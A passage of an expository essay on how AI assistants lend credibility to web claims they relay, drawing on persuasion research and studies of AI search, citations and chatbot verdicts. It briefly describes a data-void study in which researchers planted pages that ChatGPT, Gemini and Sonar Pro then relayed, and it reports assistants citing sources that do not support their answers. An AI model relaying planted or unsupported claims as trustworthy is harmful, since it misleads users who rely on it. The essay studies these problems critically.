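# How AI intermediaries transfer their credibility onto the content they relay

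## What counts as vouching for a relayed claim

Credibility transfer occurs when someone believes a claim more or less because of who relayed it, rather than because of the claim itself or its original source. A rumour may seem more credible from a doctor than from a stranger, even if both heard it from the same neighbour. AI assistants that search the web, summarise documents or act for a user constantly relay other people's claims, mostly in their own words and in the same even tone. The reader has to decide what, if anything, to infer from the assistant having relayed a claim.

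The terms used here come mostly from research on persuasion and news. Credibility is how believable a source or message seems to a reader. Researchers usually split it into expertise (the source is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (the source is likely to be honest). Because credibility is the reader's judgement, a highly credible source can still be wrong. The intermediary is whoever delivers a claim to the reader, and the original source is the page, person or document the claim comes from. *Source cues in online news* (Kang, Bae and colleagues, 2011) makes this distinction for stories that reach readers through portals and microblogs, calling the outlet that delivers the story the proximate source and those further back distal sources.

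### One page, four answers

Suppose someone publishes an unsigned web page claiming that a nonexistent cleaning spray is safe around infants. No other page mentions the spray. A parent asks an AI assistant whether it is safe, and the assistant finds the page. The assistant could answer in at least four ways.

| Answer | Wording | What has to hold for the answer to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "Yes, the spray is safe around infants." | The spray is safe. |
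| Linked | The same sentence, followed by a link to the page. | The spray is safe, and the page supports the sentence. |
| Attributed | "According to one web page, the spray is safe around infants." | The page contains the claim. |
| Appraised | "I found only one page about this spray. According to it the spray is safe around infants, but it has no named author and no test results, and I found nothing to confirm it, so I would not rely on it." | The page contains the claim, and the account of the page and of the search is accurate. |

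If the assistant gives the flat answer and the spray is harmful, the assistant was wrong, just as anyone who stated it as fact would be. This is equally true if the assistant includes a link. The linked answer makes the same claim about the spray and also claims that the page supports it, but it gives the parent a source to check.

Attribution (words or links that show whose claim it is) does not always give readers anything to inspect. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) separate links and other inspectable material from "verification signifiers", words that invoke an authority without showing it. They studied 368,644 chatbot replies that contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a user response. Of these replies, 31.9% contained broad attribution language and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The gap is probably smaller for assistants that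 search by default, since the conversations go back to April 2023 and the exported records do not always preserve links. The distinction still matters for the spray, because "According to the product's official safety page" is also an attribution, and it lends an unsigned page authority it does not have.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how often assistants relay such a page. Their opening example is a parent's question about an invented supplement, much like the one about the spray. They picked 56 topics with little reliable material on the web, published one page of their own on each, and put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro. Their page surfaced in 31% of cases. The answer contained both the page's content and a link to it in 28.6% of cases, the content alone in 1.0%, and the link alone in 1.4%. A flat answer with no link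 was therefore rare. The 28.6% combines the linked, attributed and appraised forms, and only a minority of the relayed content came with a warning.

### Asserting, reporting and endorsing

The attributed answer is hard to classify because it stays correct even if the spray is dangerous. Marsili's *Retweeting* distinguishes assertions, reports and endorsements, using a restaurant's opening time as an example. Someone who says that the restaurant opens at 5 pm asserts it. "Jenny said that it opens at 5" is a report, true if Jenny said so, whatever the opening hours. "As Jenny said, it opens at 5" is an endorsement, which indirectly asserts the opening time by agreeing with Jenny's assertion. A report differs from an endorsement in that the speaker can go on to disown the claim. A person can sensibly report that Jenny said 5 pm and add that she is mistaken, but can't sensibly agree that peas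 are legumes and then deny having meant to express a belief about peas.

A plain report can still suggest agreement. If two friends are deciding when to eat and one says, "Jenny said it opens at 5 pm," the other will gather that it does open at 5 pm. Marsili explains this with relevance theory, an account of communication according to which anyone who draws attention to something tacitly guarantees that it is worth the attention. Information about the world is worth attention only if it is true. So, unless the context suggests otherwise, the best guess is that someone passed on a piece of information because they believe it.

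The parent is in the friend's position. The parent asked about the spray, not about what is on the web, so reporting the page answers the question only if the page bears on whether the spray is safe. The assistant also chose to report that page when it could have said that it had found nothing solid. On Marsili's account, a person who knowingly passes on a falsehood this way misleads rather than lies, but still deserves criticism. The appraised answer avoids the problem by cancelling the suggestion as soon as it arises.

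Marsili writes about people, who have beliefs and intentions, but philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) reports that many think they do. Others reject the idea because asserting means deciding to say something that does or does not mirror one's beliefs, and it is far from obvious that a language model decides or believes anything. The paper replies that even if we grant this and call the output "quasi-assertion", we have not shown that it is an inhuman form of communication. The dispute matters little for the parent, because an assistant's commitments can be defined as whatever must be true for its answer to be correct, together with what a reasonable reader would gather from it, and neither depends on the machine's inner states.

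An intermediary vouches for a claim when it relays the claim in a way that gives the reader reason to think it has judged the claim sound. The intermediary vouches outright in the flat and linked answers, vouches by suggestion in the attributed answer, and does not vouch for the spray in the appraised answer. Computer scientists who study search agents use "endorsement" for something nearly as broad. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the term when an agent turns retrieved content into something for the user to trust, whether a claim, a recommendation or an action. An answer can still count as endorsement if it is hedged with a word such as "probably". Marsili uses the term more narrowly and requires an expression of agreement.

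A stricter rule would forbid both the flat and linked answers here. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes domains an AI system should affirm or deny a claim only when it can produce grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should return "Undetermined". An unsigned page would hardly meet that standard. But a bare "Undetermined" wouldn't tell the parent that the claim exists on one page and that nothing else turned up, which is useful to know. The appraised answer includes this information while respecting the point of the rule.

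### From search results to a composed answer

An assistant is entitled to suggest only as much about a page as what it has seen of the page supports. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes three steps. The model first decides from the question whether to search, and a question about a particular product can trigger a search. The system then runs the search and gives the model the results, repeating this if necessary. Finally, the model writes an answer with citations. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries.

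Each result in Anthropic's search tool consists of an address, a title, the date the site was last updated and the content. No field records who wrote the page, who links to it or how reliable it is. The model has to infer these things from the text and the address, if it does so at all. In newer versions, Claude can write code to filter the results before reading them, but this filters for relevance, so a page about the spray can pass even if it is unreliable. Developers can filter sources coarsely by restricting searches to approved domains or blocking particular ones. Search ranking may also take quality into account. OpenAI says its ranking is meant to surface relevant and reliable information, but warns that results and citations can be wrong and advises users to open the cited source and check that it supports the answer.

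A parent who had typed the question about the spray into a search engine would have seen a single hit among loosely related blogs and forum threads, with no manufacturer, shop or poison-control centre. Guerra and colleagues argue that this odd mix is itself a warning sign, and that a composed answer hides it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observe that a search engine's links delegate trust to the original websites, whereas an assistant writes the answer itself and selects references to support it.

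Explicit warnings can disappear as well. Google's *Reliable results on Search* describes a notice for searches where its systems find few signs of reliability, which says "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search." Such notices are rare. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) ran 1.4 million queries in three rounds and saw a warning banner of any kind on about 1% of them. Banners about unreliable results appeared on at most 0.021% of queries and stopped appearing in August 2024, though the researchers estimated that there were 29 to 58 times as many low-quality result pages as those banners. Because the warnings are so rare, the parent mainly loses the chance to see how short the list of results is and who is missing from it.

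### When trust in the relay is earned

None of this makes it a mistake to believe a claim more because an assistant relayed it. If the assistant passes on true claims more readily than false ones, the relaying is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let *p* be the probability that a claim of this kind, on a page of this kind, is true. Let *t* be the rate at which the assistant relays such claims when they are true, and *f* the rate when they are false. Then

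P(true | relayed) = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of all such claims that are true and get through, and the denominator is the share that get through at all. With *p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, so the parent's confidence should more than double. If *t* = *f*, the two rates cancel and the result stays at 0.30. An assistant that relays true and false claims at the same rate therefore gives the parent no reason to raise their confidence, whether it relays nine-tenths of what it finds or only a tenth. Relaying a claim makes it more believable when the assistant can tell sound sources from weak ones, and an assistant that relays little may not have that ability.

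Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, derives the same result for a layperson deciding how much a second expert's agreement with the first should count. If the second expert is just as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, Goldman calls the second a "non-discriminating reflector" and shows that the agreement adds no evidence. This holds whether the second expert agrees 80% of the time or 40%, as long as the rate is the same in both cases. Adding more experts of this kind doesn't help either. If a parent consults three assistants that all read the same page and repeat whatever they read, their agreement gives the parent no more evidence than the page alone.

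Agreement counts only if the second party could have caught the first one's mistake. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second party can use a separate source, as an independent eyewitness does. The assistant could, for example, find a regulator's record of the spray. Or the second party can test the first party's reasons against objections. Here, the assistant would check whether the page gives any grounds for calling the spray safe. Goldman writes about beliefs, but the algebra uses only rates, so it applies whether or not the assistant believes anything.

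Over-trust is the gap between the filtering a reader assumes and the filtering the assistant did. Suppose the parent assumes the assistant relays true claims at a rate of *t* = 0.9 and false ones at *f* = 0.2, but it relays anything that matches the question, so both rates are 0.9. The parent's confidence is then 0.66, but the evidence supports only 0.30. With a weak filter, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.6, the evidence would support 0.39. In both cases the parent is badly calibrated, meaning their confidence doesn't match the actual rate of being right. If the parent accepts the answer and it is wrong, that is over-reliance. Automation bias is the habit of using a system's output in place of one's own checking.

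An assistant's rates vary by kind of claim, so it is easy to over-trust. It might filter well on common medicines, where it has many sources to compare, and not at all on a product described on only one page. A parent who has found it right about fevers has evidence that it is reliable on medicines, and may carry that confidence over to the spray. The probability also depends on the prior, *p*. On topics where people plant pages to deceive, *p* may be far below 0.3, and at *p* = 0.05 even the good filter (0.9 and 0.2) raises the probability only to 0.19.

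An assistant can filter claims through its wording without withholding any. Suppose it relays every claim it finds but attaches a flag, an explicit warning that the source or claim is weak, to 10% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. An unflagged claim then deserves a confidence of 0.66, as before, and a flagged one about 0.05. A general notice that answers may contain errors, like the statement in many journalists' profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement, which Marsili discusses, may lower a reader's confidence in every claim. But because it applies equally to true and false claims, it doesn't help the parent tell them apart.

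## What research on human messengers and endorsers found

Long before AI assistants existed, psychologists were studying how much people raise their confidence in a claim because of who relayed it. In their usual experiment, they give everyone the same text, change only the name attached to it, and compare what people believe afterwards.

### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran the classic version with history students at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four articles on disputed questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of an author or periodical. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. Each article had a version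 for and a version against, and either source could appear under either version, so differences in content could not explain the result. In a seemingly unrelated survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had rated Pravda trustworthy.

The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Hovland and Weiss counted how many moved towards an article's position and subtracted those who moved away. Immediately after reading, the net shift was 23.0% for articles with a trusted name and 6.6% for articles with a distrusted one. The students had learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. The name also changed how students judged the reasoning. Among those who already agreed with an article, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 51%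 when it was not. The effect on opinion was largest for submarines, where the net shift was 36.0% with the trusted source and zero with the distrusted one. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist moved slightly more readers than Fortune magazine did.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that credible sources generally persuade more, although under some conditions high credibility makes a source less persuasive.

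Hovland and Weiss had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they could not tell whether the trusted names had raised belief or the distrusted ones had lowered it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled later experiments that did include such a group and found that messages from a credible source were no more persuasive than messages with no stated source. The paper's explanation is that readers assume a source is credible unless they learn otherwise. If so, when an assistant leaves out where a claim came from, readers will assume the source is credible. But participants in these experiments got the text from a researcher, usually in a classroom or laboratory, and may instead have taken that as a kind of vouching.

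### When the message outlasts its source

Four weeks later, Hovland and Weiss tested the students again. The net shift in opinion had fallen by 10.7 points to 12.3% for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points to 14.0% for distrusted ones, so trusted sources no longer had an advantage. Hovland and two other colleagues had found a similar pattern during the Second World War, when an army film seemed to have changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this kind of delayed rise the sleeper effect.

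Hovland and Weiss proposed that the source no longer comes to mind when people think about the claim, rather than that people forget it entirely, because many of the Yale students could still name it when asked. Among those who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source, 93% could name it right after reading and 55% could four weeks later.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect, partly because the name covered two patterns, and a 1973 review by Capon and Hulbert advised the field to stop looking for it. In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrows, which can happen just because the trusted message loses influence. In an absolute sleeper effect, the only one that means a warning has stopped working, belief in the discounted message rises more than it does among people who never saw the message.

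Kumkale and Albarracín tried to settle the question by combining 72 data sets from 24 reports. They measured change in standard deviations of opinion, a scale on which 0.2 counts as small. The typical study had only 27 people in the group with the discredited message, too few to detect an effect of that size. On average, belief in discredited messages rose by 0.08, the same as the rise in opinion in groups that saw no message. Belief in messages from credible sources fell by about 0.2, so overall the discredited messages gained only relative to the credible ones.

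An absolute effect did appear when the warning came after the message and readers had the motivation and ability to think about what they read. Belief then rose by 0.25. When the warning came first, the change stayed within 0.06 of zero regardless of readers' motivation or ability. The warning also had to work at first, because a message that persuades people despite the warning leaves little room for belief to rise later. The effect of explicit notes that a message was false seemed to fade more than the effect of disreputable names (0.22 against 0.02), but the notes always came after the message, which may explain some of the difference.

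This is relevant to the appraised answer about the cleaning spray, which reported the claim and then said why the parent should not rely on it. The warning came last, and the parent had every reason to pay attention. Putting the warning first may work better a month later, but it may also work less well at first. When attentive readers got a late warning, the message initially moved them only 0.11 above people who had not read it, compared with 0.29 in all the other conditions combined. I would not rely heavily on these numbers for a one-line answer, because the messages in these experiments averaged about 500 words and contained around five arguments, which gave readers much more to remember than a bare statement that a spray is safe.

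A trusted messenger's influence can also grow over time. Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017), in *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, showed students advertisements for an invented campus political party. In one condition, the candidates were credible but their proposals were weak, such as a webcam showing the queue at the registrar's office. After recording the students' first opinions, the researchers asked some students about the candidates and others about the proposals, then measured opinion again about 45 minutes later. Across three experiments, one with a two-week delay, support for the weak message grew among students whose attention had been on the credible candidates. Students remembered the candidates better than the arguments. Similarly, a parent might forget how thin the evidence on the spray was but remember that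 a usually reliable assistant had mentioned it.

### Who delivered the story and who wrote it

Each message in these experiments had one source, but online news often has several. Sundar and Nass (2001), in *Conceptualizing Sources in Online News*, gave 48 people the same six stories and varied only who had supposedly selected them: news editors, other users of the service, the reader, or the computer terminal. The four groups perceived the stories differently. With about a dozen people per group, the experiment is too small to measure the size of any effect well, but it does show that readers can respond to who selected a story even when the selector wrote none of it. An assistant choosing pages is in roughly the same position as that selector.

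Kang and colleagues compared the effects of proximate and distal sources, a distinction the previous section borrowed from them. They showed 231 students online news stories and varied the reader's involvement in the topic, the credibility of the portal (the proximate source) and the credibility of the original outlet (the distal source), each at two levels. *Online news portals get credibility boost from trusted sources* (2012), a press release from the researchers' university, Penn State, names the portals and outlets. Google News was the credible portal and the Drudge Report the less credible one. The New York Times was the credible outlet and the National Enquirer, a tabloid, the less credible one.

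Highly involved readers considered both the portal and the outlet. Less involved readers relied mainly on the portal, the most visible name on the page, even though Google News had not written the story and had probably used software rather than an editor to pick it. This fits a general finding in persuasion research that people with little motivation or ability to think about a message rely on easy cues, while people with more of both also examine the content.

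Another web experiment found a similar result with a person in place of the portal. Participants read a news article either on a news website or as a Facebook post shared by a well-known celebrity. On the website, the more credible they found the news organisation, the more they agreed with the article. When the celebrity shared the article, the organisation's credibility no longer mattered to readers who did not find the topic personally relevant.

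### Passing something on without recommending it

The most detailed test comparing the influence of sharer and outlet comes from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Who Shared It?* (Sterrett, Malato and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,489 American adults and showed them a mock Facebook post linking to an article on diabetes. The sharer was one of eight public figures, including Oprah Winfrey, the television doctor Dr. Oz and the US Surgeon General. Respondents first rated how much they trusted each figure on health, and were then randomly assigned a sharer they trusted or one they distrusted. The article was attributed to either the Associated Press, a major news agency, or DailyNewsReview.com, a fictitious outlet.

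On a five-point scale, trust in the article was 3.38 when a trusted sharer posted it from the invented outlet and 3.15 when a distrusted sharer posted it from the Associated Press. Trust in the sharer accounted for about 4% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The outlet accounted for less than 1%, and its effect was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Yet when asked directly, people said the Associated Press had made them more likely to trust the article. They seem to have overestimated how much the outlet influenced them.

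However, the experiment's design favored finding a larger effect for sharers than for outlets. Respondents saw a sharer they either trusted or actively distrusted, but the outlet was either one they trusted or one they had never heard of. The researchers dropped people who saw the Associated Press version but distrusted the agency or did not know it. If readers give unknown sources the benefit of the doubt, as Kumkale and Albarracín suspect, then an unknown outlet hurts the content's credibility only mildly, while a distrusted celebrity hurts it severely. A fairer test would have included an outlet with a bad reputation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that sharers matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that outlets hardly matter.

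The public figures wrote only "Check this out…", which recommends reading the article but does not endorse its claims. Trust in the article still followed trust in the sharer, as Marsili's account of reports would predict.

The experiment was not designed to measure how much an explicit recommendation would add, since everyone saw the same three words. Separating that effect from the effect of sharing alone would take one sharer, one article and several wordings, such as a bare link, "this is right" and "I haven't checked this". Comparing the bare link with the recommendation would show how much endorsement adds, and the disclaimer would show how much of the credibility transfer a messenger can cancel. The second figure would probably be more useful to someone writing instructions for an assistant.

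### Credibility borrowed from the original source

Credibility also transfers from an outlet to whoever carries its stories. According to the Penn State press release, students rated a portal as more credible when the story on it came from a trustworthy outlet, and less credible when it did not. A good portal did not improve the reputation of a poor outlet. That result concerns how students rated the outlet, not whether they believed the story, so it does not rule out credibility transfer from portal to story. A reader can think poorly of the National Enquirer and still give one of its stories more credit because Google News displayed it.

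Sources named in a story can make it more credible in much the same way. *Effect of source attribution on perception of online news stories* describes an experiment in which 48 people read otherwise identical stories with and without quotations from named sources. They rated the versions with quotations as more credible and of higher quality.

A messenger can borrow a source's credibility even for claims the source never made. In *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock message containing a true or false news item about climate change or voter identification. The item either carried a BBC News logo and link or named no source. One false item said that the Earth would cool by 2°C this century because of the Sun's natural cycle; the true version put the figure at 0.1 to 0.2°C. Participants rated the message from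 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), with 2 meaning "not sure".

| Average rating | BBC News label | No source |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| False message | 1.89 | 1.65 |

The label raised the average rating by about 0.20, slightly more than the 0.16 gap between true and false messages. A false message with the label was rated as highly as a true message without it. People who saw the label also said they were less likely to ask the sender for more information (1.55 against 1.78 on a similar scale), but their stated intention to check the message online barely changed.

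Vaccari and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that the label disrupted people's ability to tell truth from falsehood. They had predicted that it would help false messages more than true ones, and the average gains lean that way (0.24 against 0.17), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The safer reading is that the label helped both kinds of message and left readers about as poor at telling them apart as before. The effects were also small, with the label explaining 1% or less of the variation in any response.

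Participants had good reason to rely on the BBC label, which is normally informative. But the researchers attached it equally to true and false messages, so it no longer helped readers tell them apart. Readers responded to it anyway. An assistant could accidentally mislead readers in the same way by crediting a claim to a reputable organisation that never made it.

### What this predicts for an AI assistant

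If readers treat an assistant as they treat portals and sharers, people with little at stake will judge a relayed claim mainly by what they think of the assistant, even if it doesn't recommend anything. Those with more at stake will also consider the original source if they can see what it is. Each time the assistant cites a good source, its own credibility should rise, as the portal's did. The portal experiment did not test whether that credibility then carries over to a weak source in the next answer, but this carryover is what matters for a parent who has had good advice about fevers from the assistant and now asks it about a spray.

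Experiments with AI systems are the direct test of whether these findings apply to assistants. The findings may not carry over fully, partly because an assistant rewrites the message. In the experiments on portals and sharers, readers saw the article's own text with the outlet's name on it. A parent who opened the page about the spray might notice clumsy prose, a sales pitch or the missing author. An assistant's paraphrase removes the clumsy prose and the pitch, and may not mention that the author is missing. This should increase the transfer of credibility, because even a careful reader has less of the original to judge. But an assistant can also tell the reader that a page contains no test results, which a portal's banner cannot do.

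An AI assistant also answers a personal question. The students in the portal experiment read stories that researchers had given them, whereas the parent asked about the spray because a child might breathe it in. The portal evidence suggests that someone that involved should pay more attention to where the answer came from. But people often ask because they know little about the subject, so they may want to judge a source but be unable to. An answer fitted to the question may also give the impression that someone has considered this particular child, as a friend might, even though the page it came from was written for a general audience. These influences work against each other, and research on portals can't show which is stronger.

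Finally, an assistant presents many sources in one voice. A portal covers every subject but keeps each outlet's name on its own story. A friend also speaks in one voice, but usually about fewer subjects, and the listener often knows which of them the friend understands. An assistant can put a sentence from a children's hospital next to one from an unsigned page, in the same tone and with only a small link to tell them apart. Hovland and Weiss's students started with a name attached to each article, and that association weakened over four weeks, but someone reading a blended answer may never connect a claim with its source.

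## Whether readers believe a claim more when an AI relays it

In a large experiment on AI search, an AI label did not make readers believe a passage more, and it may have slightly lowered their trust. A respected news portal, by contrast, makes readers more likely to believe the passages it delivers.

### The same text with and without an AI label

For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) collected nine answers that Google's AI search wrote in January 2024, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. That spring they showed the answers to 4,927 American adults, randomly assigned to six groups. One group read them as AI search results without links. Another read the same words laid out as an ordinary Google result, with a false statement that no AI had written them. A third saw the AI answers with links. The other three groups saw the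 AI answers with an explanation of how the system works, colours marking uncertain passages, or a figure for how many users had found such information helpful.

Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated, on the same scale, how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend.

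| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label instead of AI label | +0.043 (p = 0.272) | +0.141 (p = 0.024) |
| AI answer with links instead of without | +0.091 (p = 0.030) | +0.121 (p = 0.044) |
| A bad link in the answer instead of only valid ones | −0.021 (p = 0.408) | −0.008 (p = 0.820) |

The p-values come from randomly reshuffling the experimental assignments many times and counting how often the difference was at least as large as the one observed.

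Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search on average. The gap in trust was tiny, at 0.043 points on a seven-point scale. It is statistically significant only in a regression that treats all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine, and more than a quarter of random reshufflings of the data produced a gap that large. The AI label may not have affected trust at all, but there is better evidence that it made people a little less willing to share the answers.

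The experiment also compares one intermediary with another, since Google delivered the text to both groups and neither group read the pages behind it. Measuring how much credibility an assistant transfers to a claim would require comparing people who got the claim from the assistant with people who read it on the original page.

Participants who had a college degree, worked in technology or regularly used generative AI trusted the AI answers more than other participants did. Republicans trusted them more than Democrats or people with neutral views did. Using AI may build trust in it, or people who already trust AI may use it more. If use does build trust, any penalty for the AI label has probably shrunk since early 2024, because many more people now use these tools.

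### What a link adds

Links raised trust about twice as much as the AI label lowered it. Highlighting uncertain passages had a larger effect than links, lowering trust by 0.157 points. Links raised trust most among people without a college degree, people who worked outside technology, and Democrats.

One bad link in an answer made almost no difference to readers. For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral prepared a second version with one bad link, which was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in two. They left any other links unchanged, and each participant in the link group saw three of the altered answers. Readers might still react to an answer in which every link was bad.

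The remaining two answers were already faulty when Google produced them. The answer on how governments fight inflation included policies for fighting deflation and cited an article about them. Adding the links still significantly raised trust in this answer.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested answers in which every link was irrelevant. They had 303 people each put ten questions of their own to a website, which replied with up to three sentences from GPT-4, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some of those with citations, the links came from a web search on the answer, and for the rest, the site picked links at random from those it had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a small numeral, and readers had to move the mouse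 over it to see the address.

Trust ratings averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one, and 8.17 for those with five. After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 less, a gain of about 0.13. They base their conclusion that even random citations increase trust on this gain, but it is small for an experiment of this size, and their regression tests random citations against relevant ones rather than against none.

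Much of the 0.27-point loss in trust is probably a chance difference between the people in the two groups. Readers moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. In the rest, they saw the same kind of numeral whether or not the link was relevant, and didn't know where it led. For those few checks to produce the whole loss, finding a random link would have to lower trust by nearly three points. But answers whose random citations readers had checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below cited answers in general, and people who found a random link did not trust later answers less.

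When readers checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations. Seeing a citation's address may have removed its benefit, or the readers who checked may already have been suspicious. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation and treat checking as a sign of low trust.

### Borrowing a trusted name

Seeing the name of a cited outlet may be enough to reassure readers. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, describes interviews by Generative AI in the Newsroom (GAIN), a research initiative at Northwestern University. All 20 interviewees preferred getting information from AI to going directly to a news publisher. They scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. According to Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, participants called this "a transitive property", meaning that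 because they could trust CNN, they could trust what the AI was telling them.

This reasoning works only if CNN reported what the assistant says it did, because CNN's editors check its stories and not the assistant's account of them. As with the linked answer about the spray, a reader who never opens the link has to assume that the page supports what the assistant wrote.

AI assistants have often failed to source their answers properly. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports on a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists evaluated 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers, including claims that the cited source did not support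 and answers with no source. Newer assistants may do better.

In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged AI answers partly by the kinds of sources the answers cited, such as government websites, academic papers and mainstream news organisations. Some thought one credible source was enough. But participants also doubted that AI systems could reliably provide genuine sources, and several remembered links that were fabricated or would not open. Interviews like these can't establish how common such reasoning is.

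In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 countries and territories said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who never use the service in question, so they don't show how often its users click through. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, which suggests that around four in ten of those users (4 divided by 9) say they regularly click through, although people may overstate how often they do it.

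A news source can also lose trust when an AI assistant makes an error in relaying its content. According to the foreword to the EBU and BBC report, 42% of adults would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. The BBC and the polling company Ipsos also surveyed 2,000 UK adults about who should be responsible. Ponsford reports that 36% said AI providers should ensure the quality of AI answers, 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules, and 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary introduced the error. A larger share, 35%, instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news.

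In Kang and colleagues' portal experiment, carrying a story from a poor outlet damaged the portal's reputation. The BBC survey suggests that an assistant's mistakes can also damage a good outlet's reputation, but respondents were saying what they would do after an error they knew about. A reader who doesn't notice the error has no reason to blame anyone and will go on believing that the outlet reported something it didn't.

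### When the AI gives a verdict

According to the Reuters Institute, 33% of people who use chatbots for news have asked one how reliable a news source is.

In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested how readers respond to an AI's verdict. Each of 1,000 participants rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they would be to share them. A control group saw no assessment. A second group saw bias ratings from Ground News, which classifies news by political leaning, and a third saw the same ratings reversed. The fourth group saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate.

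The paper's title overstates the result. Ground News ratings raised average perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT's assessments close behind. ChatGPT's assessments increased willingness to share more than the ratings did, and they influenced readers more evenly across the political spectrum. The Ground News ratings worked well when a headline matched the reader's politics, but readers discounted the ratings when it didn't, and conservatives were less persuaded by them than others were. The number of likes and shares on a headline had no measurable effect on its perceived accuracy.

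Participants gave the highest accuracy ratings to headlines that ChatGPT had called accurate and the lowest to those it had called inaccurate. Some of that difference may not come from ChatGPT's credibility, because readers might have doubted the headlines it called inaccurate anyway. Also, a bias rating describes which way a story leans, whereas ChatGPT's label rates whether the story is true, and a verdict on truth should affect accuracy ratings more no matter who gives it. Researchers would need to attribute the same verdict to an AI and to an institution to find out whether readers defer more to the AI. The experiment does suggest that readers of different political views take an AI's explicit verdict seriously, so a well-judged flag would help them, but a careless endorsement would do harm.

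### When the AI is good company

An assistant can also gain credibility from how it talks. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared list and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) gives the example of a false answer claiming that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

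People who got the more conversational version found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain that a friendly, tailored reply is less likely to trigger the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. This supports the earlier suggestion that a parent may find an answer more credible because it seems tailored to their child.

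The experiment also tested ways of countering the effect. Some participants saw no verification tool. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they had to press to check the answer before continuing, or an optional button for checking it. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button pressed it. People who already doubted the answer were probably more likely to press the optional button, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of checking. The compulsory button largely avoids this problem.

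Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes readers worse at telling true claims from false ones. The style might raise belief in true answers just as much. In that case, more readers would still believe the false claim about ginger, but the gap in belief between true and false claims would stay the same.

Readers can tell a good deal from the content alone. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), people each read one of three health dialogues. The average credibility rating was 5.30 for the accurate dialogue and 3.73 for a moderately pseudoscientific one. Ratings of a strongly pseudoscientific dialogue, which included claims about electromagnetic fields from muscles, did not differ significantly from those of the moderate one. The paper presents this lack of difference as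 theoretically important, but its statistics imply only about 30 people per group, too few to rule out a real difference.

### Low trust in AI, high belief in what it writes

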